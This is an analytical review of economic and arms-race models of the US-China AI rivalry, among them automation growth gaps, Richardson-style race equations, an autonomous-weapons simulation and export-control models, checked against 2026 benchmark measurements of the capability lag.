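Y = (K / f)^f × (L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

where K is capital, L is the number of workers and f is the share of tasks that machines do. While people still do some of the tasks, each extra machine adds less than the last. When f reaches 1, twice as many machines produce twice as much, and growth depends only on how fast the economy builds them. Latham-Proença takes a rate of 18% a year from a simulation by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, people invest 56% of output and a tenth of the capital wears out. (0.5 × 0.56 − 0.10 = 0.18.)

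In the central scenario, growth at the frontier rises from 2% to 18% over 15 years. This is another difference from Davidson's curve, on which growth never stops accelerating. Poorer countries get the same boost ten years later. The delay costs them the growth they would have had in those ten years, so once both groups have the full boost B, an undelayed country is richer than a delayed one by a factor of

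e^(B × D)

With a boost of 16 percentage points and a lag of ten years, a poor country would be e^1.6, or 4.95, times as rich without the lag as with it. The gap between rich and poor countries would grow slightly less, by a factor of about 4.4 over 25 years, because Latham-Proença assumes that poorer countries would otherwise grow half a percentage point faster than rich ones.

The next table applies the formula to other lags and to partial automation. Each figure is the undelayed country's income divided by the delayed country's, after both have the full boost.

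| Lag | All remaining tasks automated | Three quarters | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 5 years | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 years | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 years | 25 | 7.5 | 3.1 |

Whether followers ever close the gap depends on later growth, which the model does not specify. Latham-Proença describes four possibilities. If growth stays at 18% everywhere, the gap stays fivefold. If the boost fades, the gap closes, because the follower keeps growing fast for some years after the frontier has slowed down. If growth keeps accelerating, as Davidson expects, the gap keeps widening. If followers grow faster than the frontier, they catch up while everyone is still growing quickly.

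Latham-Proença hopes for convergence but doesn't assume it, because convergence would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy, but machines have to be paid for. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, the economist Phil Trammell discusses why poor countries could stop catching up with rich ones.

Even assuming a fixed lag may be too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, pointed out that many countries have never finished adopting earlier technologies. Britain was about five times as rich as Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as rich today. Latham-Proença concedes the point and adds that a lower ceiling on automation in poor countries would make the gap larger.

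### What a large follower could expect

The formula for the lag doesn't include a country's size, so a country of a billion people automates on the same date as a country of a million if machines and labour cost the same in both. Latham-Proença counts China as part of the frontier and leaves it out of the calculation, so the fivefold gap isn't a forecast for China and the United States.

The formula still applies to them. Suppose people in China do the same work for half the cost. If machines cost the same in both countries and their costs halve every three years, China automates three years later, and American output rises by 62% relative to Chinese output. If machines also cost half as much in China, the two countries automate at the same time. If machines cost 60% less in China, it automates about a year earlier than America, and its output rises by 17% relative to America's.

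On this view, a large follower overtakes if its head start in automation, multiplied by the boost, exceeds the log gap. Davidson's rough shares of world output, 25% for the United States and 20% for China, give a log gap of 0.22. To overtake, China would need to automate about 1.4 years before the United States, which in this example requires machines about 64% cheaper than American ones. Cheap machinery could therefore matter more to China than its size does. These figures assume that the two countries would otherwise grow at the same rate.

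On Davidson's curve, by contrast, size is a direct advantage. With the same shares, China would need a growth constant more than 25% better than America's. World Bank figures cited by Latham-Proença show income per head growing by 5.3% a year in China and 1.9% in the United States from 2016 to 2024. With those as starting rates, China would be ahead in about five years. But a constant fitted to China's recent growth would probably be too high, because part of that growth comes from catching up, which gets harder near the frontier.

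Davidson and Latham-Proença disagree most about diffusion. Davidson thinks a leader would need a large, coordinated effort to keep followers from catching up. Latham-Proença thinks followers will fall behind even without one, because automation is a bad investment where wages are low and capital is expensive. They disagree partly because they have different countries in mind. Davidson's example is Germany, which has high wages and plenty of factories, so Latham-Proença's formula would also give it a short lag. For a middle-income country with cheap labour and some industry, Davidson's argument implies catching up unless the leader makes that effort, while Latham-Proença's implies falling behind.

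*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) simulates the world economy to 2100. As in Latham-Proença's model, capital moves towards the frontier, where technology is better. With transformative AI, the United States ends the century with 25.3% of world output and China with 16.9%. This American lead is lasting, but far short of the dominance that Davidson considers possible. It also depends on the calibration, which gives the United States better technology than China throughout the century.

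## What changes when the rivals react to each other?

When two rivals react to each other's spending, the gap between them can close even as both spend more and more. The rival that started behind may end up ahead if it reacts more strongly or at lower cost. The growth models of Davidson and Latham-Proença can't show this, because neither country responds to what the other does. Most models that include such responses come from the study of arms races.

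### Richardson and Forrester

Between the world wars, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race with two equations:

dx/dt = k × y − a × x + g

dy/dt = l × x − b × y + h

Here x and y are the two countries' armaments. The reactions, k and l, are how much each country adds to its arms per year for every unit the other has. Richardson called a and b fatigue, meaning the cost and weariness that hold a country back as its own arsenal grows. The grievances, g and h, make a country arm even against a rival that has no arms.

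Suppose both reactions are 0.2, both fatigue terms are 0.3 and both grievances are 3. Each country then settles at 30 units, where reaction and grievance add 9 a year and fatigue takes away 9. If both reactions double to 0.4, there is no such resting point, and both arsenals end up growing by 10% a year. A race runs away when

k × l > a × b

This condition has the same form as Sytsma's condition for a growing lead, but Richardson's loop connects the arsenals of two countries rather than two advantages of one country.

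The gap behaves quite differently from the total. If both countries have the same reactions, fatigue and grievances, subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(x − y)/dt = −(a + k) × (x − y)

In the runaway example, both arsenals grow without limit, but the gap between them halves about once a year. The rivals' reactions to each other therefore act as balancing feedback on the gap.

The follower can overtake if it reacts more strongly than the leader. If fatigue is the same on both sides and both arsenals grow without limit, the ratio of the follower's arsenal to the leader's tends towards √(l / k), where l is now the follower's reaction and k the leader's. A follower that reacts twice as strongly ends up about 41% ahead, however far behind it began. But the equations leave out the size of each economy, so a small country in the model can outspend a large one forever.

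In 1984 Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, turned the equations into a simulation of the American and Soviet nuclear build-up. In this version, according to Wilmes, each state builds weapons because it wants to be superior to the other by some margin. A stripped-down form of the idea shows what the margin does. Suppose country A wants m_A times as many weapons as it believes B has, B wants m_B times as many as A, and each closes its shortfall over about r years. Both arsenals then end up growing at

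(√(m_A × m_B) − 1) / r

If each country wants an arsenal 10% larger than the other's and takes two years to react, both arsenals grow by 5% a year. If they react in one year, the rate is 10%. Two countries that want only parity can race as well. If each overestimates the other's arsenal by 25%, each in effect aims for 25% more than the other has, and with a two-year reaction time both arsenals grow by 12.5% a year.

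### The Dutch model of two nations

At TNO, a Dutch research organisation, Wilmes extended Forrester's approach to autonomous weapons. In the model, the leader (the dominant nation) and the follower (the rising nation) have the same three connected parts but different numbers.

The budget part starts from GDP, which grows at a fixed rate. A share of GDP goes to defence, and part of that buys autonomous systems such as drones. If a nation wants more of these systems than the money covers, it raises defence's share of GDP and spends less on other weapons.

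In the build-up part, each nation estimates the other's fleet after a delay of three to nine months, with an error of up to 25% either way. It multiplies the estimate by the margin it wants and orders the systems it lacks. The margin rises if the other side has better systems, more personnel or more conventional weapons. New orders need authorisation and then years of development before they join the fleet, and each nation eventually retires its old systems.

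The technology part gives each new drone system the sophistication and autonomy available when its nation develops it. A fleet's average quality therefore improves only as new systems come in, which gives a follower with a small fleet Gerschenkron's advantage of starting late. If the follower has 100 old systems, adding 100 new ones makes half its fleet modern, while a leader with 1,000 old systems needs 1,000 new ones to do the same.

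The feedback loop begins when one nation adds systems or improves them. The other sees the threat after a delay, raises its desired margin, finds money and builds. The first nation then sees a larger threat. Each is only trying to close a gap, but their reactions make both fleets grow. The winner is the nation with the higher score after 30 years, where the score is the number of systems multiplied by their average effectiveness.

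### What the ranges build in

For the 5,000 runs without special policies, Wilmes and van Waas drew more than 60 inputs with Latin hypercube sampling, a method that spreads the draws evenly over each range. The thesis lists the ranges, of which these matter most here:

| Input | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at the start | $2 trillion to $20 trillion | $0.8 trillion to $2 trillion |
| GDP growth per year | 1% to 7% | 5% to 10% |
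| Autonomous systems at the start | 1,000 to 5,000 | 100 to 1,500 |
| Operators per system, before autonomy reduces the need | 0.5 to 10 | 0.01 to 2 |
| Maintainers per system | 0.01 to 5 | 0.01 to 5 |
| Cost per person | $50,000 to $250,000 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Settings of the technology S-curves | 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 |

The growth ranges overlap, but if the two rates are drawn independently, the follower grows faster about 93% of the time. At the middle of the ranges, the leader's economy starts 7.9 times as large as the follower's and is still 2.7 times as large after 30 years. At those growth rates, the follower would need about 59 years to overtake the leader in GDP, so faster growth alone can't explain why the follower so often wins the weapons race within 30 years.

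Cheaper crews explain more. At the middle of the ranges, the operators and maintainers of one system cost the leader about $1.16 million and the follower about $193,000, a sixth as much. If both nations spent the same share of GDP on crews, the leader could at first staff about 30% more systems. After eight years the follower could staff as many, and after 30 years more than twice as many. (This leaves out the price of the systems and the crews that more autonomy would save.)

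The number of operators in the model represents a nation's ethical standards, since insisting on human control requires more people. Wilmes and van Waas ask whether the leader should consider relaxing its standards. The simulation can't be used to decide this, because weaker human control saves money in the model and has no drawbacks.

The leader starts with better technology, but the later paths of both nations come from identical ranges (last row of the table). The leader therefore has no lasting advantage in research.

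The race also has no effect on either nation's economic growth in the model. In about 29% of runs, at least one nation's defence spending passes 46% of GDP at some point, yet its GDP grows as before. Wilmes thinks even 10% would be hard to sustain, but keeps growth fixed partly to make races easier to identify. An arms industry might also raise GDP, which would make spending a smaller share of it. Fixing growth is reasonable for studying when races begin but less so for studying who wins, because a realistic ceiling on spending would probably favour the leader, which has the larger economy.

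### How the races end

A run counts as an arms race if a nation's defence spending, as a share of GDP, rises by more than half within five years. About 40% of the runs qualify, which contradicts the statement in the paper's abstract that "most" runs end in races. In 79% of the races both nations raise their spending this fast. In 9% only the leader does, and in 13% only the follower.

All the runs with extreme spending count as races, but only about 15% of the other runs do. The 40% figure therefore depends heavily on spending levels that probably no country could maintain.

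Races are more common when both nations react quickly, partly because of how a race is defined. In the formula above, with margins of 10% and economies that don't grow, a two-year reaction time raises spending by 28% in five years, too little to count as a race, while a one-year reaction time raises it by 65%, which is enough. Races are also more common when the follower starts with few weapons and its AI improves quickly. They intensify when the follower's systems approach or pass the leader's in quality, because the leader then starts buying in bulk. However, the computer search for the conditions behind races accounted for only a quarter of them, so Wilmes identified most of these patterns by comparing averages.

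The leader wins 24% of the races in the thesis and 26% in the paper, compared with 50% of the runs without a race. It wins about 40% of all runs. Wilmes concludes that the leader should stay out of races, but the percentages don't establish that, because runs with and without races have different inputs. An input such as fast-improving AI on the follower's side would help the follower even if the leader never reacted. Isolating the effect of racing would require running the same inputs twice, once with the leader's reaction switched on and once with it off.

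### Denial and limits on autonomy

Wilmes also tested two kinds of policy, running the simulation 1,000 times for each version. In the first, both nations agree to cap autonomy at level 5 of a ten-level scale, where a system carries out its own suggestions once a person approves them. In the second, the leader limits the follower's access to components, skilled people or funding.

The last column of the table below combines the two win rates, weighted by how often races happen.

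| Policy | Runs with a race | Leader wins, if there is a race | Leader wins, if there is none | Leader wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap from the start | 24% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap from year 15 | 30% | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap once a nation reaches level 5 | 32% | 10% | 48% | 36% |
| Limits on components and talent | 35% | 18% | 54% | 41% |
| Limits on funding | 14% | 54% | 68% | 66% |
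| All three limits | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |

The cap makes races less frequent, but the leader loses more of those that remain. Wilmes explains that nations that can't compete on quality compete on numbers instead. Less autonomous systems also need more operators, who are the leader's largest expense. Each side counts the other's new recruits as a threat, so the two compete partly by recruiting.

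Wilmes and van Waas treat the cap as a bad outcome for the leader and suggest that the follower might push for it. The last column supports this only weakly. With a cap from the start, the leader wins as many runs overall as it does with no policy, with two fifths fewer races. (The text of the thesis gives the leader's wins under a cap as about a third, lower than its table implies.) Their practical objection is stronger. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily check how autonomous software is, particularly when civilian products use the same technology.

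Slowing the follower's technology helps the leader much less than the paper's abstract suggests. Limits on components and talent alone leave the leader's overall share about the same (a difference of one or two points in 1,000 runs could be chance), because the follower builds more systems of lower quality. Limits on funding prevent this and raise the leader's share to 66%. Adding the limits on components and talent raises it to 85%, because the follower can no longer switch between building more systems and building better ones.

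Much of this success also follows from the model's assumptions. The funding limit applies whenever the follower's fleet matches the leader's in number, and the other two apply whenever it matches the leader's in quality. All three stop when the follower falls behind again. In one run, the funding limit took effect four times in 30 years. The winner is the nation with the higher product of number and quality, so the policy directly limits the two factors that decide the result. The policy also costs nothing and always works, whereas some goods get past real export controls.

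These policies can provoke retaliation, unlike those in Sytsma's tests. When both nations limit each other's funding, components and talent, no races occur, and the leader wins 97% of the runs. The follower gains nothing from retaliating because mutual obstruction mostly preserves the starting order. In the few runs the follower wins, the leader needs unusually many operators.

All the experts Wilmes consulted were based in the Netherlands and connected with defence, and Wilmes judged the policies from the leader's point of view. Different experts might have changed how the model's nations perceive threats, or added diplomacy and trade, which the model leaves out.

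### Export controls and Chinese investment

A 2025 model applies the idea of mutual reaction to chips. Its equations, in *Appendix 3. Mathematical Formulation of the Simulation*, are

dX/dt = a(Z) − b(Y)

dY/dt = c(X) − d × Y²

dZ/dt = e(X, Y)

X is the intensity of American export controls, Y is China's investment in its own technology, and Z is how close the global technology system is to splitting in two. The parameter a sets how strongly controls respond to the state of that system, and b sets how strongly Chinese investment counteracts them. Tighter controls increase Chinese investment at a rate set by c. The squared term makes further investment harder as investment grows, and e describes how the two policies together drive the split.

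The appendix describes a, b, c and e in words but gives no formulas for them. It also gives no value for d and no starting values. The choice of formulas and values determines the result. In the simplest case, with Z held constant, a and d equal to 1, b(Y) equal to Y and c(X) equal to X, controls and investment both settle at 1. If a doubles, investment doubles and controls become four times as strict.

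The sign of b matters even more. The appendix describes b as the effect of Chinese investment on how well the controls work, but the equation subtracts this effect from how strict they are. A government might instead tighten controls that were working less well. With the sign reversed to reflect that response, controls in the simple example never stop rising.

The second half of the model uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error rule from computer science. For every situation s and action i, the program keeps a score Q, its estimate of all the rewards that will follow. After each move it corrects the score:

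new Q(s, i) = old Q(s, i) + α × [reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q(s, i)]

The learning rate α sets how far each experience changes the score, and γ sets how much future rewards count. *Appendix 2. Q-learning Simulation Model Assumptions* gives α as 0.8 and γ as 0.9, with all scores starting at zero and 1,000 rounds of learning. Suppose an action earns a reward of 10 each time. Its score becomes 8 after the first try. If the best score in the next situation is 5 by the second try, the action's score rises by 0.8 × (10 + 0.9 × 5 − 8) = 5.2, to 13.2.

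The situations are low, medium and high technology gaps. The modeller set higher rewards for "Increase" when the gap is low or medium, and for "Maintain" when it is high. Unless actions change the future gap, the program can only learn to do what the modeller already rewards. The appendix doesn't include how actions change the gap, how large the rewards are, or whether they differ between the United States and China. It is also unclear how the equations and the learning rule fit together, because both change X and Y.

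In the reported results, controls fluctuate, Chinese investment rises quickly and then slows, and the global system gradually splits. The slowdown follows directly from the squared term. None of the three equations measures either country's AI capability, so the model can't show whether China catches up.

The historical material is thin as well. *Appendix 1. US Restrictions Timeline* lists American measures from 2018 to 2024 but gives no number for how strict each one was, such as the addition of 34 firms to a blacklist. A modeller who counted the events would count some twice, because the 2022 order to Nvidia to stop selling its best chips to China appears under both August and September. There is no series for Chinese investment. An earlier Q-learning model of the chip rivalry, *When the chips are down* (Woods, 2023), also used simulated data. Woods chose the method because it doesn't assume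 fully rational players who know each other's strategies, which is an advantage over much of game theory. Both models simulate how a rivalry might unfold under chosen rules, but neither tests those rules against what the two governments did.

### Ten runs and a bug

In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race*, countries react to each other through market share, and a country with a small share usually invests more. A country "dominates" when its returns reach a ceiling of one billion, and several can do so at once. At least two countries dominate in each of the ten runs. The United States dominates in all ten, China in nine and Germany in seven. The program reports −16 runs without a dominant country, which the preprint attributes to "a small bug". Subtracting all 26 cases of domination from the ten runs gives that number. A more serious problem is that the formula for returns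 makes them fall when a country invests more, although the preprint describes them as rising with investment.

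## Do the models' inputs match what had been measured by late 2026?

Qian and Liu's curve shows the capability gap between China and the United States nearly closed by the end of 2025. In late 2026 the gap remained, though it was only 3% on one index. The figures on deployment don't show which country's use of AI is accelerating faster. Evidence on feedback is more limited, and most of it suggests that a lead in AI technology was not yet self-reinforcing.

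### Where the 3% comes from

On the fitted curve, the American lead in AI efficiency is 3.4% at the end of 2024 and about 0.03% a year later. In October 2026, newspapers reported a lead of about 3%, which the curve passes in January 2025.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) traces the number to Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. It is based on LiveBench, an index that scores models' answers to questions, puzzles and tasks. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg story, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score.

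Bloomberg Intelligence put the AI gap between the US and China at 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that it fell to 6% in June. These percentages compare just the best model from each country, and only three of LiveBench's top 15 models in October were Chinese.

Other percentages don't fit this series. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index, published in April, put the gap at 2.7%, below Bloomberg Intelligence's 9% for May. A percentage also means little on a scale without a natural zero. Qian and Liu note that the American lead on Chatbot Arena was 1.7% in February 2025, within 30 rating points. A model with a 30-point lead wins about 54% of votes. If the website added 1,000 points to every rating, the model would still win about 54%, but its percentage lead would shrink.

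### The lag in months

Another way to measure the gap is by how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, from mathematics to hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking and compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a later figure for the same comparison. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), measures Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, on two scales.

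| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, general capability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| DeepSeek, cited by CAISI | The same model, on tests that DeepSeek chose | 2 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
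| Mantell and Stewart | Best open-weight model in October 2026, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests explains most of the spread. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a public science test, so the two probably didn't run the model very differently. CAISI also fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, which reduces the risk that a US agency would pick tests that Chinese models do badly on.

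The apparent size of the American lead can depend heavily on which tests are used, as Kimi K3 shows. After its release, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Moonshot had published 35 test results for the model, 24 of them on images or on agents' tasks. On a hard mathematics test that Moonshot left out, Kimi K3 did worse than an American model seven months older, according to scaling01. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged between 28 and 29.

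Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months in hacking. In 2026, UK AISI found a shorter lag of 4 to 7 months. The October figure suggests that the lag didn't narrow much further, although Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests. Other recent estimates include two to three months, which Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University gave China Daily, and nine months, which Ahmed considered possible in November.

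One model's inputs are close to estimates based on ECI scores. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 uses trend lines through ECI scores to estimate that Chinese models were 6.1 months behind in July and would match Mythos Preview, the strongest model Anthropic had announced by then, 11 months after its April launch (range roughly 9 to 14 months). Gan took both numbers from a scenario, so the agreement may be partly luck, and the 11-month figure depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

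### Why points, months and value can move differently

The lag in months depends on both the gap in points and the leader's pace. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gap of 7 points is a lag of six months. If the leader's pace doubled and the follower stayed six months behind, the gap would double to 14 points.

Capability also rises in jumps as new models are released. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, open-weight models scored 8 points below closed ones on average but were only four months behind. The frontier normally takes about seven months to gain 8 points. The lag was shorter because the newest closed models had improved unusually sharply on their predecessors.

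Saturated tests, on which the best models already answer nearly everything correctly, shrink the percentage-point gap between models' scores. If the leader's odds of solving a task are four times the follower's, the follower gets 20% on a test where the leader gets 50%, and 96% on an easier test where the leader gets 99%. The gap falls from 30 points to 3, although neither model has changed. Very hard tests also shrink the gap, because both models score close to zero.

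In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and level with it on another. It is 34 points behind on PortBench, where models rewrite programs in other programming languages. CAISI describes PortBench as one of two held-out tests, meaning that developers couldn't have trained on the questions. GPT-5.5's combined rating across all the tests is 460 points higher, which corresponds to about 14 times the odds of solving a task.

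Qian and Liu average gaps of this kind and treat the result as a difference in AI efficiency. The table shows the results of applying their method to CAISI's scores and using the resulting efficiency in their Model 4 equation, assuming both countries put 15% of their capital into AI. American output in year 20 is $21.3 trillion.

| Tests used | Average American lead | China's AI efficiency | China's output in year 20 |
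|---|---|---|---|
| The seven tests that weren't held out | 9 points | 631 | $24.5 trillion (15% ahead) |
| All nine | 14 points | 601 | $23.8 trillion (12% ahead) |
| The two held-out tests | 34 points | 515 | $21.6 trillion (1% ahead) |

China still overtakes in every row because the equation requires so little convergence. But its lead ranges from comfortable to almost zero, even for the same model tested in the same month.

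Saturation doesn't fully explain the 3% on LiveBench, because the scores there are still well below 100 and the leader's odds are only about 17% better. V4.1 Flash is also newer than the model CAISI tested, so some of the narrowing since the spring is probably real.

Unreleased models distort every comparison of public ones. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and scaling01 suspected in July that American laboratories were holding back their best models. Kimi K3 had a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week before it, scores 162, and by the autumn the same company's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At 14 points a year, Kimi K3's deficit had grown from between five and six months to nine. (Chinese companies may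 have had unreleased models too.)

A model in which AI speeds up AI research should include unreleased systems, because a laboratory can use its best system internally long before selling it. Unreleased systems produce nothing for the rest of the economy, so a model of output should arguably ignore them.

The gap in economic value between two models can differ from the gap in test points or in months. If one model gets 99% of steps right and another 98%, then on a 100-step job that fails if any step is wrong, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%, so a one-point gap on a test of single steps becomes a nearly threefold gap in finished work. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

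But when both models are good enough for a task, the customer looks at the price. On hacking tasks that both could solve reliably, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than a small American model of similar ability. China's price advantage is therefore large against the leader's flagship models but uncertain against its cheap ones.

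Models can also score well on tests long before they produce much economic value. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the excitement over its results in January 2025. They judge that by August 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

### Is Chinese adoption accelerating faster?

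Two comparisons of AI adoption that each use the same method in both countries give opposite results. The SAS survey behind Qian and Liu's figures found higher adoption among Chinese organisations, while Microsoft estimates higher adoption among working-age Americans. Both could be right. Adoption by firms can be much higher than adoption by people, since an organisation counts as a user even if only one department uses AI.

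Neither comparison shows that adoption is accelerating, because that would require at least three measurements made in the same way. Microsoft's figure for the United States rose in early 2026, but a rise between two dates shows only growth. Qian and Liu's figure of 15% of Chinese enterprises in 2023 and the SAS survey's 83% use different definitions, so they cannot be read as a more than fivefold rise in adoption.

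Qian and Liu report that the share of American enterprises using generative AI rose from 33% to 68% in one year, which counts against their slower S-curve for the United States.

Robot installations are the most comparable series. IFR's estimate for China implies that installations there rose almost 30% in 2025, compared with 11% in the United States. But the American slowdown had ended, and one strong Chinese year after a weak one doesn't establish a trend.

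There are only rough estimates of the number of AI agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that computing hardware could soon support nearly 2 billion agents worldwide if they all ran on cheap models. This is an upper bound, and Stewart doesn't divide it between countries. Qian and Liu's schedules still look slow by comparison. Their two countries together have about 324 million agents after twenty years, and China's number takes 30 years to double. Stewart also notes that near-daily use of AI by people has already more than doubled. If agents multiply this fast, the 20% acceleration that Qian and Liu give China matters little, and the supply of compute probably matters more.

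Token counts show that Chinese models are popular, but they don't measure deployment in China. V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a website that gives developers access to many companies' models, with about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days, or less than 3 trillion a day. Fireworks, an American company that runs models for its customers, handles over 40 trillion a day according to figures in Cloutier and colleagues, so OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. Many of OpenRouter's users are also outside China, and their work adds to other countries' output.

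### Does AI speed up AI research?

Sytsma's results depend mostly on λ_x, the parameter that determines whether a lead in technology is self-reinforcing. The main reason to expect λ_x to be positive is that better AI could speed up AI research.

By October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

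In November, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if research was getting harder and AI's help only made up for it, or if releases came faster but each brought a smaller improvement. The October finding is better evidence about the overall pace because it uses a measured index, whereas an executive giving an interview has a product to promote.

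Writing code is also only part of research. If it takes up a third of a team's time, even free and instant code makes the team at most 1.5 times as fast. Sytsma's upper limit for λ_x supposes that research becomes four times as fast, which would require AI to do at least three quarters of the work. Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart's answer to whether the models could automate the organisation was "not yet". Stewart reports that OpenAI's spending on AI for its own programming was rising sharply, but that measures how much the company uses AI, not how much faster its research goes.

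Public test scores don't show acceleration either. OpenAI's o1-mini had an ECI score of 136.6 in September 2024. At 14 points a year, the frontier would reach about 165 two years later, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Some companies may be improving faster than the frontier as a whole. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview.

Faster research would widen the gap only if the leader kept most of the benefit. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which matched the best American model at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill useful for research experiments. The measured gap is therefore a more direct test than research speed. In Sytsma's technology equation, every term except the one with λ_x is zero or positive as long as the leader is also ahead in deployment and hardware. If λ_x were 0.25, the middle of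 its positive range, the log gap would double in less than three years even if the other terms were zero.

The Chinese lag has averaged seven months since 2023, and most estimates from 2026 are between four and eight months. λ_x therefore seems to have been below zero so far, unless China's deployment was already large enough to offset a positive value. The lag so far provides little evidence about what happens once AI can do most of the research by itself, which is the case Sytsma's positive values are meant to cover.

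### Does wide use improve models?

Learning from deployment, Sytsma's β, is harder to observe because good models attract users. Anthropic's scores have risen fast, and programmers use its models heavily. That use may have improved the models, or the models may have attracted the programmers. Sytsma's equations have a separate parameter for each effect, but estimating them separately would take something like a comparison of similar models trained with and without user data.

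China's most widely used models are mostly open-weight, and people can run them privately without sending any data back to the developer, as UK AISI points out. A Chinese model could therefore spread around the world while its developer learned very little from its use. To overtake by learning from use, as in the feedback example with a deployment lead, a follower would need to collect data from its users.

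Distillation works in the opposite direction, because a rival can learn from the outputs of a competitor's deployed model. Starting around August to October 2025, Chinese laboratories improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 lists distillation as one possible reason. Others include that it is easier to follow a known path and that the index covers skills that are easy to train for.

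| Assumption | Measured by late 2026 | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The capability gap is about 0.03% by the end of 2025 (Qian and Liu) | About 3% on LiveBench in October 2026; mostly 4 to 8 months on broader tests | No, though the gap has narrowed |
| Gaps in test scores measure AI efficiency (Qian and Liu) | The same Chinese model trails by 9 or 34 points, depending on the tests | No |
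| American AI stops improving (Qian and Liu) | The frontier rises by about 14 ECI points a year | No |
| China's yearly gain in agents rises by 20% over twenty years (Qian and Liu) | No count of agents by country; robot installations up 7% in 2024 and almost 30% in 2025 | Open |
| Chinese firms use AI more widely (Qian and Liu) | 83% of organisations against 65%, but 15.4% of adults against 26.3% | For firms, but the reverse for people |
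| American robot installations keep slowing down (Qian and Liu) | Up 11% in 2025 | No |
| The follower is 6 months behind and needs 12 to catch up (Gan) | About 6 and 11 months in the middle of 2026 | Yes, on one analyst's estimate |
| A technology lead feeds itself (five in eight of Sytsma's runs) | Steady progress at the frontier; no lasting growth in the lag since 2023 | Not so far; open for more automated research |
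| Wide use improves the technology (Sytsma) | No measurement that separates this from good models attracting users | Open |
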